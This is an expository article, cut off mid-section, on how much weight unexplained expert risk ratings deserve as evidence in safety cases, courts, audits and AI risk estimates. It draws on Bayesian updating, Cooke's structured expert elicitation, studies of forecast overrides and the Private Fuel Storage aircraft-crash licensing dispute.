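# Unexplained expert risk ratings as evidence in safety cases, courts, audits and AI evaluation

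## Safety cases, risk ratings and what it means to leave one unexplained

A risk rating is a number, category or phrase that states how likely or how serious a harm is, such as 95%, "improbable" or "very low". Regulators use such ratings to decide whether a plant may open, courts use them in lawsuits, and auditors meet similar estimates in company accounts. Many ratings are judgement-based, which means they rest at least partly on an expert's opinion and not on a calculation that others can repeat. Sometimes the expert does not explain how they reached the rating, and someone else has to decide what it proves.

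In an invented example, a company wants to store a flammable solvent in a new tank, and one of its engineers has to rate the risk that the tank overfills and the vapour catches fire. The company's formula multiplies a likelihood score from 1 to 5 by a severity score from 1 to 5. Products up to 6 count as "low", 8 to 12 as "medium", and 15 or more as "high". The engineer enters 3 and 4 and gets 12, a medium rating, which would require the company to fit a second shut-off valve. She thinks the formula overstates the risk for this tank, so she changes the rating to "low" and writes only "low" in the file.

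She may well be right. But an inspector who opens the file a year later can't tell that the formula gave "medium", or how far she moved the result. With severity fixed at 4, a likelihood score of 2 gives 8, which is still "medium", so she would have had to cut the likelihood score from 3 to 1. Her change is an undisclosed adjustment, which means a change to a figure or category that leaves no record of its size or its reason.

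### What a safety case is

The engineer's file would normally form part of a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces the practice to the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988. Before safety cases, safety assurance in industries such as energy and petrochemicals had mostly meant complying with design rules, and critics objected that a company could follow every rule without assessing its system as a whole.

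*Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) calls for AI developers to adopt safety cases and divides a case into four parts. For the tank, the objective might be to keep the yearly chance of a fire below some limit. The argument would be that a fire needs the level alarm and the shut-off valve to fail together, and that this will hardly ever happen. The evidence would be test records, inspection reports and the engineer's rating. The scope would be this tank, this solvent and this maximum fill level, so the case would no longer apply if the company switched to a more volatile solvent.

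The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR), which regulates Britain's nuclear sites, looks for much the same thing. *Safety cases*, the guide it issued to its inspectors in June 2026, asks for a clear trail from claims, through arguments, to evidence. An unexplained rating does not fit this trail well, because a company that files "low" as evidence is filing another claim, which needs evidence of its own.

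The organisation that runs the hazardous activity owns the safety case. ONR calls this organisation the dutyholder and holds it legally responsible for an adequate case, whoever drafts it. Offshore, the duty generally falls on the operator of a production installation and on the owner of any other kind of installation, according to Oil & Gas UK's *Environmental Component of the Safety Case*. The dutyholder is also supposed to be the main reader. ONR says in *Nuclear safety cases reset to remove complexity and duplication* (2026) that it wants cases that people use to run a site safely, not documents that exist mainly to satisfy the regulatory process.

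Someone other than the writer then reviews the case. Under the UK Ministry of Defence's procedure, described in ASEMS Online's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024), a summary report goes to a project safety committee, which includes an independent safety auditor if the project has one. A named person with delegated authority then authorises the report, and by doing so accepts the risk. The decision is usually whether to build, start up, modify or keep operating a system. According to Buhl and colleagues, the reviewer starts by assuming that the system is unsafe, and the case has to persuade them otherwise.

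Buhl and colleagues acknowledge the criticism that safety cases create false assurance because adequate ones are very hard to write and review. They also concede that there is little empirical evidence that safety cases work, although most practitioners believe they do. The criticism is especially strong when a case relies on unexplained ratings, because even a competent reviewer can't redo a bare rating of "low" the way they could redo a stress calculation.

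### Where judgement enters a rating

The engineer's judgement had shaped the tank rating before she overrode the formula. She chose which scenarios to consider, including an overfill but perhaps not a lorry reversing into the tank. She chose the data, which might have been an industry-wide table of valve failures rather than the site's eight years of maintenance logs. She estimated the likelihood as 3. Somebody at the company, perhaps years earlier, had also decided where each category begins, and if "low" had run up to 12, she would have had no need to override the formula.

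None of this is improper. Rae and Alexander (2017) observe in *Forecasts or fortune-telling* that safety analysis frequently relies on human estimates of how likely specific events are. But the adjustment is easier to lose from the record than the other judgements. A list of scenarios, the name of a dataset, an input score and the limits of a category usually survive somewhere in the paperwork, where a reviewer can question them. An expert who overwrites the output removes the only figure that would have shown she changed it.

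Both British bodies are wary of expert judgement but do not condemn it. ONR tells its inspectors to expect a case to give its key assumptions, the basis for each, and some account of how sensitive the result is to them. It lists expert judgement "without sufficient rigour and challenge" and judgement bent on producing a "positive" answer among the symptoms of a poor case. The Ministry of Defence accepts judgemental material as part of the evidence. However, it ranks deductive arguments, whose conclusion is already implicit in the evidence, first, inductive arguments, which extrapolate from evidence, second, and arguments that need expert testimony or custom and practice to reach their conclusion last. The ministry also requires a written justification, with evidence, from any official who decides against independent specialist advice. If the engineer had worked under a similar rule for departures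 from the formula, the inspector would have a written justification to review.

### Four degrees of explanation

"Unexplained" is too blunt a word for what experts actually put on file. It helps to separate four degrees of explanation, here with the entry the engineer might have made under each:

1. The rating alone. "Overfill fire: low."
2. Factors listed but not how they were combined. "Overfill fire: low, having regard to the valve type, the inspection history and the training of the operators."
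3. Reasoning given but data withheld. "The formula gave medium (3 × 4). I cut likelihood to 1 because the manufacturer's tests of this valve show far fewer failures than the industry table assumes. The manufacturer does not allow us to release the tests."
4. Reasoning and data that others can check. The same entry, with the test results and the scoring sheet attached.

The second entry is only slightly more informative than the first. A reader learns which factors the engineer considered and can at least object that she forgot the level alarm. But the same three factors could just as easily accompany a rating of "medium" or "high". The third entry is much more informative because it commits her to a claim that could turn out to be false. A reviewer can ask whether the manufacturer tested the valve with this solvent, or whether better valve data justify a drop of two points.

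The degrees measure what a reader can check, so a rating with everything attached can still be wrong. They also depend on who the reader is. If the manufacturer shows its tests to the regulator in confidence, the regulator has the reasoning and the data, while people living near the tank have only the reasoning.

### Admissible, weighty, sufficient

People who argue over whether an unexplained rating "is evidence" are often arguing about three different questions. Admissibility is whether a court or tribunal may consider the rating at all. Evidential weight is how far the rating should move the decision-maker, which we can quantify by asking how much more likely the engineer would be to write "low" if the risk were low than if it were not. Sufficiency is whether all the evidence together is enough for the party with the burden of proof, which must establish a fact and loses on that point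 if the evidence falls short.

A trial court deals with all three, in that order. The U.S. Code's *Rule 702* (2023) governs expert witnesses in United States federal courts. It requires the side that calls an expert to show the judge that, more likely than not, the opinion rests on sufficient facts or data and on reliable methods reliably applied. The judge does not have to agree with the opinion. The drafting committee's notes on the 2000 version quote an appeal court's remark that reliability is a lower standard than correctness. They also quote the Supreme Court's remedy for "shaky but admissible" evidence, which is cross-examination, contrary evidence and careful instruction on the burden of proof. Experience can be a sufficient basis for an opinion, but a witness who relies mainly on experience must explain how it leads to the conclusion.

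Judges themselves have confused the first two questions. The drafting committee's reporter writes in *The 2023 Amendment to Federal Rule of Evidence 702* (Judicature) that the amendment rejects lower-court decisions that treated defects in reliability as a matter of weight. A judge who leaves such a defect to the jury as a question of weight lets the jury hear an opinion that the rule should have kept out.

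A licensing body mainly decides whether a safety case is sufficient. ONR tells its inspectors to judge whether a case is adequate on the available information, however the dutyholder has presented it, so they will consider an unexplained "low" rating, but the application may still fail. A court reviewing an agency's decision assesses the evidence less directly. In the United States, it commonly asks whether the agency's findings of fact were supported by substantial evidence, meaning evidence that a reasonable mind might accept as adequate, so judges may uphold a finding they would not have made themselves.

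Auditors, who hear from no opposing party, must decide whether they have enough good evidence for their own opinion. *AS 1105*, a standard from the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB), which sets the rules for audits of American public companies, divides this into sufficiency, which measures quantity, and appropriateness, which measures relevance and reliability. More evidence does not make up for poor quality. Answers from the company's own staff are never enough by themselves to support a conclusion that a control works. Where the company relies on a specialist, the auditor has to evaluate the specialist's data, significant assumptions and methods, and needs more persuasive evidence the more the company can influence the specialist's judgement. The tank engineer works for the company that would have to pay for the valve, so an auditor following these rules could not accept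 the engineer's "low" rating without evaluating the data, assumptions and methods behind it.

The burden of proof can reverse the practical effect of the same unexplained rating. If the company needs a licence and has to show that the tank is safe, the missing explanation counts against the company. If a neighbour sues and has to prove that the tank is dangerous, the neighbour loses unless someone offers better evidence, even though the bare "low" still proves very little.

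### Why the expert's opinion cannot simply be left out

Data can often replace expert opinion for common events, but not for the rare events that safety cases mostly exist to prevent. In an illustrative sketch, Buhl and colleagues define unacceptable risk as a chance of one in ten million or more per year of causing an event that kills at least 1,000 people. Suppose someone wanted to show from the operating record alone that a system stays below that line. If the yearly chance is *p* and the years are independent, the chance of *N* years without the event is (1 − *p*)^*N*. To rule out *p* = 10⁻⁷ with 95% confidence, that chance has to fall below 0.05, which takes about 30 million years without the event, or a thousand years at each of 30,000 identical plants.

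So analysts break the rare event into more ordinary ones, such as a valve that sticks or an operator who misses an alarm, and build the estimate from those. Data may exist for these smaller events, but analysts still have to judge whether they occur independently and whether the list is complete.

Rae and Alexander reviewed evidence from several disciplines and conclude that expert judgement plausibly deserves special standing, but only for well understood local causal mechanisms. An engineer who has maintained valves of one type for twenty years deserves to be heard on how often they stick, but she doesn't deserve the same deference on how likely the whole site is to suffer a kind of fire that nobody has yet seen. They also find that estimates improve with suitable elicitation techniques and when several experts' opinions are combined. They find no evidence that fuzzy algorithms, neural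 networks or other complicated processing do better than simple ways of combining opinions.

Since judgement is unavoidable, the useful dispute is about whether the expert has explained it and whether anyone has tested it. The Ministry of Defence wants people with direct knowledge of the subject to carry out an early review of any assumption that evidence cannot replace. It also wants the arguments in a safety case challenged throughout the system's life "in an attempt to refute them". If an engineer writes that the manufacturer's tests justify a lower score, her colleagues can try to refute that claim, but if she writes only "low", they can only offer a rating of their own.

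### Good reasons to withhold a basis

Experts and companies sometimes have good reasons not to disclose the basis of a rating. The clearest is security, because a full account of why an attack on a plant would fail may also help an attacker succeed. Even so, the Ministry of Defence expects unclassified safety documents to be open to inspection by other departments, safety regulators and authorised public representatives, and considers an exemption unlikely without strong evidence that release would seriously compromise national security or operational goals.

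Trade secrets are another reason for leaving a rating unexplained, as with the valve manufacturer's tests. Client confidentiality is also a reason, as when a consultant bases a rating on failures that she saw at other firms and promised not to discuss. Some knowledge is also hard to put into words. An experienced inspector may hear that a pump is about to fail but be unable to describe what she hears.

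A good reason for not explaining a rating excuses the expert, but the reader still has only what is on the page. Similarly, when a third party attaches restrictions to the evidence it supplies, the PCAOB requires the auditor to consider how they affect the reliability of that evidence, even if the restrictions are understandable.

The remedy depends on why the rating is unexplained. A reviewer with security clearance can read a classified analysis, a confidentiality agreement can cover a manufacturer's data, and a consultant can often remove her clients' names. When experts can't put what they know into words, reviewers can test them. For example, an inspector could listen to fifty pumps, some of them known to be faulty, while a reviewer counts how often she is right.

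An expert can also keep data secret without keeping the reasoning secret. The manufacturer's terms stopped the engineer from attaching the test results, but they allowed her to write that the formula had given "medium" and that she had cut the likelihood score by two points because of tests she could not release.

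## How much an unexplained estimate should change a decision

An inspector who finds only "low" in the file still has to decide how far to believe it. Bayes' theorem supplies a rule for this, which is easiest to state in odds. A 20% chance that a system is unsafe means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. The rule is:

odds of "unsafe" after the rating = odds before × P(rating if unsafe) / P(rating if safe)

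A rating's likelihood ratio is the probability of that rating if the system is unsafe, divided by its probability if the system is safe. Forensic examiners use the same kind of ratio, for instance when they compare a shoeprint with a suspect's shoe. If the ratio is 1, the rating should change nothing. The further the ratio for a "low" risk rating falls below 1, the more that rating should reassure an inspector.

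### The same word from two engineers

Suppose the inspector thinks, before she opens the file, that 20% of tanks like this one are unsafe. A discerning engineer writes "low" for 90% of safe tanks and 30% of unsafe ones. An unsafe tank is therefore one third as likely as a safe one to be rated "low" (0.3/0.9), so a "low" rating reduces the odds that this tank is unsafe from 0.25 to 0.083, which is a probability of about 8%. Equivalently, out of 1,000 tanks, the engineer writes "low" for 720 of the 800 safe ones and 60 of the 200 unsafe ones, so 60 of the 780 tanks rated "low", or about 8%, are unsafe.

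Suppose 200 of 1,000 tanks are unsafe, and a lenient engineer writes "low" for 90% of the safe tanks and 80% of the unsafe ones. Of the 880 tanks rated "low", 160 are unsafe, which is about 18%. A "low" rating should therefore reduce the inspector's estimate of the chance that a tank is unsafe only slightly, from 20% to about 18%.

Both engineers write the same word, so without reasons or a track record the inspector can't tell which of them wrote it. If she thinks the two are equally likely, the chance that the tank is unsafe is about 13%. If she has to refuse any tank with more than a 10% chance of being unsafe, she refuses this one, though she would approve it if she knew the discerning engineer had written the word. A company with a good engineer can therefore lose an approval by not letting the engineer explain her rating.

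A duty to give reasons should also reduce the share of unsafe tanks that get a "low" rating, because an engineer who has to cite valve tests will find it harder to write "low" for a tank with bad valves. The size of that reduction has to be measured.

The rule also shows how good a rater must be before her word alone is enough. To lower the probability that a tank is unsafe from 20% to 1%, the inspector needs a ratio of about 1/25. An engineer who writes "low" for 90% of safe tanks must therefore write it for fewer than 4% of unsafe ones. To establish that with 95% confidence, the inspector would need a record of her catching about 80 unsafe tanks in a row, which is more than most engineers have encountered.

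### When a colleague agrees

If an equally discerning colleague also rates the tank safe without seeing the engineer's file, the odds that it is unsafe again fall to a third of what they were, taking the probability from about 8% to under 3%. This assumes that the colleague is no more likely than usual to err on the unsafe tanks that the engineer wrongly rated safe.

If the colleague simply signs under the engineer's "low", he would have signed whether or not the tank was safe, so his ratio is 1 and the chance stays at about 8%. Most real cases lie in between. Suppose that after reading the engineer's "low" he agrees with it for 95% of safe tanks and 85% of unsafe ones. His signature then lowers the chance from 7.7% to 6.9%. Two people who never speak can have the same problem if both take their failure rates from the same industry table, because an error in the table would mislead them both.

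The decision analyst Peter Morris developed this approach in papers from 1974 and 1977. He treated an expert's stated probability as data, which the decision-maker should interpret by considering what that expert would be likely to say if each possibility were true. With several experts, the decision-maker must also judge how their errors are correlated. The theory is hard to fault, but applying it requires the very knowledge that a reader of an unexplained rating lacks.

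Christian Genest and James Zidek surveyed the alternatives in 1986, including formulas that pool experts' probabilities without modelling each expert. These formulas have drawbacks too. With a simple average, for example, the result can depend on whether the inspector combines the estimates before or after accounting for new evidence. Suppose one expert puts the chance of "unsafe" at 10% and another at 50%, and then both learn of a valve test with a likelihood ratio of one third. If each expert updates first and the inspector then averages, she gets 14.3%. If she averages first and then updates, she gets 12.5%. Logarithmic pooling, which here means taking the geometric mean of the two odds, gives 10% in either order. But it lacks other attractive properties, such as the simple average's guarantee that the pooled probability of an event depends only on the probabilities the experts gave that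 event.

### The balance of evidence and its amount

In *A Treatise on Probability* (1921), John Maynard Keynes distinguished the balance of the evidence, meaning how far it favours one side over the other, from its amount, which he called its weight. A single percentage does not separate the two. New evidence always adds to the weight, but it may shift the balance in either direction or leave it unchanged.

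Suppose one inspector has examined five tanks of this type and found one unsafe, while another has examined 500 and found 100 unsafe. Both could put the chance that the next tank is unsafe at 20%. If it is unsafe, the first inspector's record becomes two unsafe tanks out of six, or 33%, while the second's becomes 101 out of 501, which is still about 20%.

An expert's unexplained "20%" could come from either inspector. A reader deciding whether to commission more tests would want to know which, because more tests are likely to change one inspector's estimate but not the other's. Keynes used "weight" to mean something different from evidential weight.

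### Cooke's classical model

Since the reader's trouble is that she doesn't know the rater's record, one remedy is to create a record. Roger Cooke of Delft University of Technology built a method around this idea and called it the classical model, after classical statistical testing. It is a form of structured expert elicitation, a documented procedure for obtaining, testing and combining experts' estimates. Goossens and Cooke, in *Expert judgement*, describe how it works:

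1. The analyst chooses test questions from the experts' own field, known as seed variables. The analyst knows the answers, or will learn them during the study, and the experts do not. Ten questions are enough.
2. For every test question, and for every question the study actually cares about, each expert gives three values: one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance.
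3. The analyst computes a calibration score from the test questions. An expert's three values create four ranges, and if her probabilities are right, the truth should land in them 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The score is the probability of a mismatch at least as large as the observed one if the expert's probabilities were right. With 20 test questions, the expected counts are 1, 9, 9 and 1. An expert who gets 5, 5, 5 and 5 has given ranges that are far too narrow, and her score is below 0.001.
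4. The analyst computes an information score, which is higher when the expert concentrates her probability in a narrower range. Without it, an expert could do well by giving enormous ranges.
5. The expert's weight is proportional to calibration multiplied by information, and drops to zero if calibration falls below a cut-off. The analyst sets the cut-off at the level that makes the combined panel perform best on the test questions.
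6. The analyst takes the weighted average of the experts' probability distributions, and scores this combination on the test questions as if it were another expert.

Three experts might have calibration scores of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.0002 and information scores of 1, 2 and 4. With a calibration cut-off of 0.05, the third expert gets no weight, despite giving the narrowest ranges. Multiplying the two scores gives 0.5 and 0.2 for the other experts, so their weights are 71% and 29%. Another purpose of the cut-off is to ensure that experts maximise their expected score in the long run only by stating what they really believe.

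Cooke requires what he calls scrutability. All data and processing tools must be open to peer review, including the experts' names and individual assessments, and competent reviewers must be able to reproduce the results. Goossens and Cooke also want interested parties to commit to the method before they see the results. Anyone who later rejects the results must then explain what is wrong with the method.

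None of the scores depends on an expert's reasons. An expert could answer every question without explanation and still earn most of the weight, because the test results help the reader estimate P(rating if unsafe) and P(rating if safe), which she would otherwise have to guess. Others can check all the arithmetic used to combine the experts' estimates, but the estimates themselves may still be unexplained.

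In *Fifteen years of expert judgement at TUDelft*, Goossens, Cooke and colleagues count more than 800 experts and 4,000 variables in studies that Delft and its partners have run with these methods, on subjects from nuclear accidents and volcanoes to bacteria on chicken. A study usually involves four to twenty experts, each for a few hours to a week, and takes between one person-month and one person-year in total.

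In a study of landfill sites, specialists refused to estimate how often individual components fail because, they said, there was too little field evidence. The researchers instead asked them which failure in each pair was more likely. This method gives a ranking but no measure of uncertainty. A ranking may be more honest than a percentage, but it is of little use to a regulator who has to apply a numerical limit.

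### How well weighting by performance works

Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, examined 33 professional studies conducted between 2006 and March 2015. In all but one study, weighting experts by performance beat weighting them equally on the test questions. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the analysts had used the same questions to set the weights.

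A fairer test sets the weights on some questions and scores the panel on others. Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, did this for 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 test questions. In a study with ten questions, for example, they would set the weights on eight, test on the other two, and repeat this for all 45 possible splits. Performance weights gave the better combined score in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two methods were equally good, the chance of 42 or more would be about two in ten million.

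A score that multiplies calibration by information typically improved by a factor of 1.63, entirely because the ranges were narrower. Calibration was slightly worse, averaging 0.43 compared with 0.54 for equal weights. A perfectly calibrated assessor would average 0.5.

Asking for ranges also improved the single best guess. One panel of 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 raw ground beef samples had tested positive for salmonella, and the correct number was 200. The average of the experts' middle values was 533, but combining their distributions gave a middle value close to 200, whether the experts were weighted equally or by performance. Across 570 predictions, averaging the experts' middle values produced errors typically 1.65 times as large as those of the best performance-weighted method.

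The results for individual experts matter more to a reader who has only one unexplained estimate. About three-quarters of the 530 experts had calibration scores below 0.05, which means their stated probabilities fitted the answers badly. Colson and Cooke (2018), in *Expert elicitation*, report a similar result for the 33 earlier studies, where fewer than a third of the experts were statistically accurate. An inspector who knows only an expert's field and job title should not assume that the expert's "90% certain" ranges will contain the truth nine times in ten.

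Some experts were better than others at the test questions, so weighting by performance did not just reward chance. Cooke and colleagues tested this by shuffling each panel's answers among its members 1,000 times, which keeps the answers but removes any lasting difference between people. If only chance separated the experts, the real panel's average calibration should have landed in the top 5% of its shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20, although about a fifth of the panels may still have had no lasting differences between experts.

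It is harder to settle whether people who do well on test questions also do well on the real question. Rae and Alexander recount a dispute about this between Cooke and two critics, Fergus Bolger and Gene Rowe. The critics argue that test questions mainly measure skill at expressing uncertainty, so a well-calibrated person who knows little about the subject could outscore a specialist who is closer to the truth but overconfident. Cooke replies that the weights are meant to measure calibration, and that there is no reason to think calibration on the test questions fails to carry over to the real one. The shuffling test can't resolve the dispute because it also uses only the test questions.

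The weights can also be unstable. A 2018 study of ice sheets had 20 experts and 16 test questions, which gave 560 ways to choose the 13 questions that set the weights. Eight experts received some weight in at least one of these combinations, and for seven of them the weight ranged from zero to one. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation supports the method but not any particular set of weights. Cooke also co-authored all three validation papers, so an outside replication would be very useful.

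Simple averaging remains a serious rival to Cooke's method. If one expert guesses too high and another too low, their average is never further from the truth than the worse guess, and its error is no larger than you'd expect from picking one of the two at random. Rae and Alexander cite a 1989 review by Robert Clemen, who concluded after twenty years of research that an equal-weight average is often the best choice. Newer data favour Cooke's method when the aim is a well-calibrated range and someone can write good test questions.

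Choosing the questions is the hard part when the harm is rare. Goossens and Cooke suggest asking about related quantities that can be measured, such as toxicity in animals for toxicity in people, or the spread of a gas cloud at 1 kilometre for its spread at 50. For the tank, an analyst could ask the engineer about valve failures and alarm response times. Good answers would support the engineer's estimates for those parts, but would give much less support to an estimate for the whole site.

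### When experts overrule a formula

The tank engineer changed a rating that a formula had given her. Researchers have studied such changes in fields where the outcome soon becomes known.

Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues (2009), in *Effective forecasting and judgmental adjustments*, collected more than 60,000 forecasts and outcomes from four supply-chain companies. Software forecast demand for each product, and the company's planners could then change the forecast. In three of the companies, the changes improved accuracy on average. Large changes tended to improve accuracy, while small ones often reduced it. Upward changes were much less likely to help than downward ones.

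Fildes and Goodwin (2007), in *Good and Bad Judgment in Forecasting*, give more detail on the same companies, which were a retailer, a food company, a pharmaceutical subsidiary and a maker of cleaning products. Planners at the food company changed 91% of their forecasts. At the three companies other than the retailer, the changes cut the average percentage error by 3.6 points. More than a third of the upward changes went in the wrong direction, and the average error would have fallen by over 20 points if the companies had allowed only downward changes. Fildes and Goodwin blame optimism for the bad upward changes. Large changes did better than small ones, and they think this is because planners need nerve to make a large change, so they tend to have a good reason for it.

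At the retailer, upward changes appeared to double the average error, from 32% to 65%. The planners were often estimating how much stock would cover all but the most extreme demand, rather than forecasting likely demand, but they still called the result a "forecast". Anyone who read the figure as a prediction of likely demand would have misunderstood it. The same could happen with the tank if the engineer meant "low compared with our other tanks" and the inspector read "low enough to approve".

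Few of the reasons for these changes were kept. In a separate survey of 149 forecasters, mostly in the United States, 69% of companies claimed to record the reasons for adjustments. Fildes and Goodwin found that none of the four companies they observed did so effectively. They recommend recording every reason, because otherwise planners can't learn which kinds of reason tend to be right.

*Forecast value added in demand planning* (Fildes, Goodwin and De Baets, 2025), a later analysis, is less favourable to the planners. It pooled about 147,000 forecasts from six studies and found that planners' adjustments typically improved accuracy and bias for only just over half of the products, though the results differed between datasets.

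Overrides have a worse record in criminal justice. Many prison and probation services score offenders with an actuarial instrument, which adds up fixed points for facts such as age and past convictions, and then let staff change the risk category. The meta-analysis *The Accuracy of Recidivism Risk Assessments for Sexual Offenders* (Hanson and Morton-Bourgon, 2007) found that unstructured professional judgement was consistently the least accurate way to predict reoffending. Structured professional judgement, where the assessor works through a set list of factors but decides how to combine them, fell on average between unstructured judgement and the actuarial instruments, though its results varied.

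The 2009 journal version covered 118 samples and 45,398 offenders in 16 countries. Only three of the studies tested overrides directly, and in all three the changed ratings predicted reoffending less well than the original scores. In 2012, Wormith, Hogg and Guzzo also found that overrides reduced accuracy, using a different instrument in Ontario.

The two fields may differ because of what the expert adds. A demand planner may know that a promotion starts next month, which the software cannot take into account. A probation officer often reweighs facts that the instrument has already counted. If so, the first question about the tank is whether the engineer knew something that the formula left out. The manufacturer's valve tests would qualify, but a general feeling that the formula is too cautious would not. Her reduction from 3 to 1 was large, but it lowered the estimated risk, and optimism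 and concern for her employer's budget would both push her estimate in that direction.

### When a safety judgement deserves special standing

Demand planners find out within weeks whether they were right, and probation services find out within years. Someone who rates the risk of a major accident may never find out. Rae and Alexander base much of their argument on this difference. They identify three advantages an expert might have over other people (private information, an understanding of the causes, and a general talent for forecasting) and ask which of these could help with rare accidents.

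Experts' private information does not help much. Insurance underwriters judged mortality risks only slightly better than lay people, even though researchers had designed the task to resemble the underwriters' daily work. That small advantage disappears when experts must predict the future and have few similar events to learn from. Experts then tend to give narrower ranges than lay people without being more accurate.

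Large tournaments have found some people with a talent for forecasting, but the questions were mostly about politics and other news. Organisers identified the best forecasters from their past results, and there are too few major accidents to do the same for safety experts.

Understanding of causes is the only ground on which Rae and Alexander would give experts special standing. This advantage is greatest where a few physical laws from one field determine the outcome. An engineer can calculate the load on a beam or the spread of a fire much better than a lay person can. The advantage shrinks when it's unclear what the model should include. Their example is climate change, where predicting how much a given rate of emissions will change temperatures is a very different task from predicting how governments will respond.

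Rae and Alexander's argument is a problem for formal safety targets. Standards for safety-critical systems can demand failure rates too low for anyone to demonstrate, so experts who estimate such rates get no feedback on their estimates. Rae and Alexander say that an expert who states such a figure is in practice endorsing the design and the process behind it, even if they express it as a probability. On this reading, the tank engineer's "low" means something like "a competent person looked at this and was satisfied", which has some value but isn't a measurement of the risk.

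They would prefer experts to describe risks more and quantify them less. They found no gain in accuracy from complicated methods, and warn that such methods can still make people more confident. Cooke's results partly address this warning, since test questions do measure accuracy, but only for quantities similar to those in the test. For an accident that has never happened, both sides have to rely on the expert's account of the causes, and have nothing to examine if she hasn't given one.

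### Stating ignorance separately

For catastrophic risk from AI, there are no past cases to count and no obvious test questions, and estimates differ widely. *Beyond P(doom) for AI Risk* (Lohn, 2026) mentions a study in which a sceptical group put the chance of an AI-induced existential catastrophe at 0.001 and a concerned group put it at 0.25. Lohn, of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that a single probability is the wrong form for such an estimate because it merges randomness with ignorance.

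Lohn gives the example of a six-sided die. You have seen three sides, of which one has a star and two are blank. One side is known to have a star, so what Lohn calls the Belief that a star will come up is 1/6. Up to four sides could have stars, so the Plausibility is 4/6. Someone who extrapolates from the visible sides would give a probability of 1/3. The gap between Belief and Plausibility is due to ignorance about the three unseen sides.

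Lohn proposes that experts give three numbers that add up to one: their certainty that the catastrophe will happen, their certainty that it won't, and their ignorance. For the die, these are 1/6, 2/6 and 3/6. He gets a probability by dividing the first number by the sum of the first two. The sceptics could then have meant (0.0005, 0.4995, 0.5) and the concerned group (0.0005, 0.0015, 0.998). These triplets reproduce the two stated probabilities, which are 250 times apart, but both groups would be equally certain that the catastrophe will happen. They would differ only in their certainty that it won't and in their ignorance.

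Lohn also discounts an expert's estimate by her reliability. Suppose she is 20% certain of catastrophe and 80% certain of none, and the analyst considers her 30% reliable. The analyst multiplies both certainties by 0.3 and assigns the rest to ignorance, which gives (0.06, 0.24, 0.7). Her probability is still 20%, because the ratio between the certainties hasn't changed, but the 0.7 shows how little supports it. This is close to Keynes's distinction between the balance of evidence and its amount. The ratio corresponds to the balance, and greater ignorance indicates a smaller amount.

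In Lohn's worked example, two experts independently judge a catastrophe and are 15% and 20% confident that it will happen. If the remaining 85% and 80% are ignorance, their combined Belief in catastrophe is 0.32. If they are instead 85% and 80% confident that no catastrophe will happen, the standard Dempster's rule gives 0.042. For that second case, Yager's rule counts the conflict between the experts as ignorance and gives a Belief of 0.03 with a Plausibility of 0.32. The combined Belief can therefore differ about tenfold depending on what the experts meant by the remainder. For experts who have merely read the same articles, Lohn recommends a version of logarithmic pooling, because their agreement adds no new evidence.

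The method has weaknesses, several of which Lohn admits. Different combination rules give different and sometimes paradoxical results, and experts have had less practice with Belief and Plausibility than with probabilities. His conversion to a probability also fails in extreme cases. An expert with a triplet of (0.01, 0, 0.99) has almost no evidence for a catastrophe and none against it, yet the formula converts her triplet to a probability of 100%.

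His practical proposal doesn't depend on the formulas. He wants policymakers to keep asking how likely a catastrophe is, but also to ask how strong the evidence for it is and how strong the evidence against it is. An expert could answer both new questions with bare numbers, leaving the reader with three unexplained figures instead of one. The questions are more useful if the expert must also name the evidence.

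## The pilot-avoidance estimate in the Private Fuel Storage licence

An expert can name all her evidence and still not explain how she got a number from it. In a licensing dispute in Utah, three retired Air Force officers gave eight reasons for a pilot-avoidance estimate of 95%, and the judges refused to rely on it.

In 1997 Private Fuel Storage, a consortium of American electricity companies, asked the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) for a licence to store spent reactor fuel above ground in Skull Valley, about 50 miles southwest of Salt Lake City. The consortium planned to put up to 4,000 concrete and steel casks, each nearly 20 feet high, on the reservation of the Skull Valley Band of Goshute Indians. F-16 pilots from Hill Air Force Base fly down the valley to reach a training range, and the State of Utah objected that one of their jets might crash into the casks.

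A three-judge Atomic Safety and Licensing Board, independent of the NRC's staff, heard the evidence in 2002 and ruled for the State on 10 March 2003. *Partial Initial Decision (Regarding “Credible Accidents”)* (2003) depends mainly on one input. The applicant claimed that a pilot about to eject from a failing F-16, who could still steer it, would turn it away from the casks 95% of the time.

### The crash formula and the one-in-a-million limit

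A nuclear site in the United States must be able to withstand every accident that the NRC considers "credible". For power plants, the threshold is one in ten million per year. In 2001 the NRC's commissioners set a looser threshold of one in a million per year for this store, because a damaged cask would do less harm than a damaged reactor. The applicant could therefore show either that a crash was less likely than that or that a crash would do no serious harm. It chose to argue about likelihood, and it had the burden of proof.

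The NRC's staff had a standard formula for the yearly chance that an aircraft hits a site:

P = C × N × A / w

C is the crash rate per mile flown, N is the number of flights per year, A is the site's effective area in square miles, and w is the airway's width in miles. Multiplying C by N gives the expected number of crashes per year along each mile of the route. Dividing by w gives the expected number per square mile of airway, and multiplying by A gives the expected number that would hit the site each year.

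The board settled on 2.736 × 10⁻⁸ crashes per mile, 7,040 flights a year, an area of 0.1337 square miles and a width of 6 miles, which gives 4.29 in a million per year, more than four times the limit. These inputs also involved judgement, because the Air Force kept no count of flights through the valley itself and the usable width depended on how close pilots liked to fly to the mountains. But even the lowest estimate from any party, 1.29 in a million from the NRC's staff, was over the limit.

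The applicant therefore proposed multiplying the result by a fifth factor, R, for the share of crashing planes that would not avoid the site:

R = 1 − (R1 × R2) = 1 − (0.90 × 0.95) = 0.145

R1 is the chance that the pilot still has enough control and time to steer away, and R2 is the chance that a pilot in that position does so. Applying this factor would have reduced the board's estimate from 4.29 in a million to 0.62 in a million, and the store would have passed.

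Utah argued that the formula had four factors and that nobody could add a fifth. The board disagreed, because the formula comes from staff guidance and an applicant may justify another method. The applicant still had to prove the values of R1 and R2.

### R1, which the judges could check

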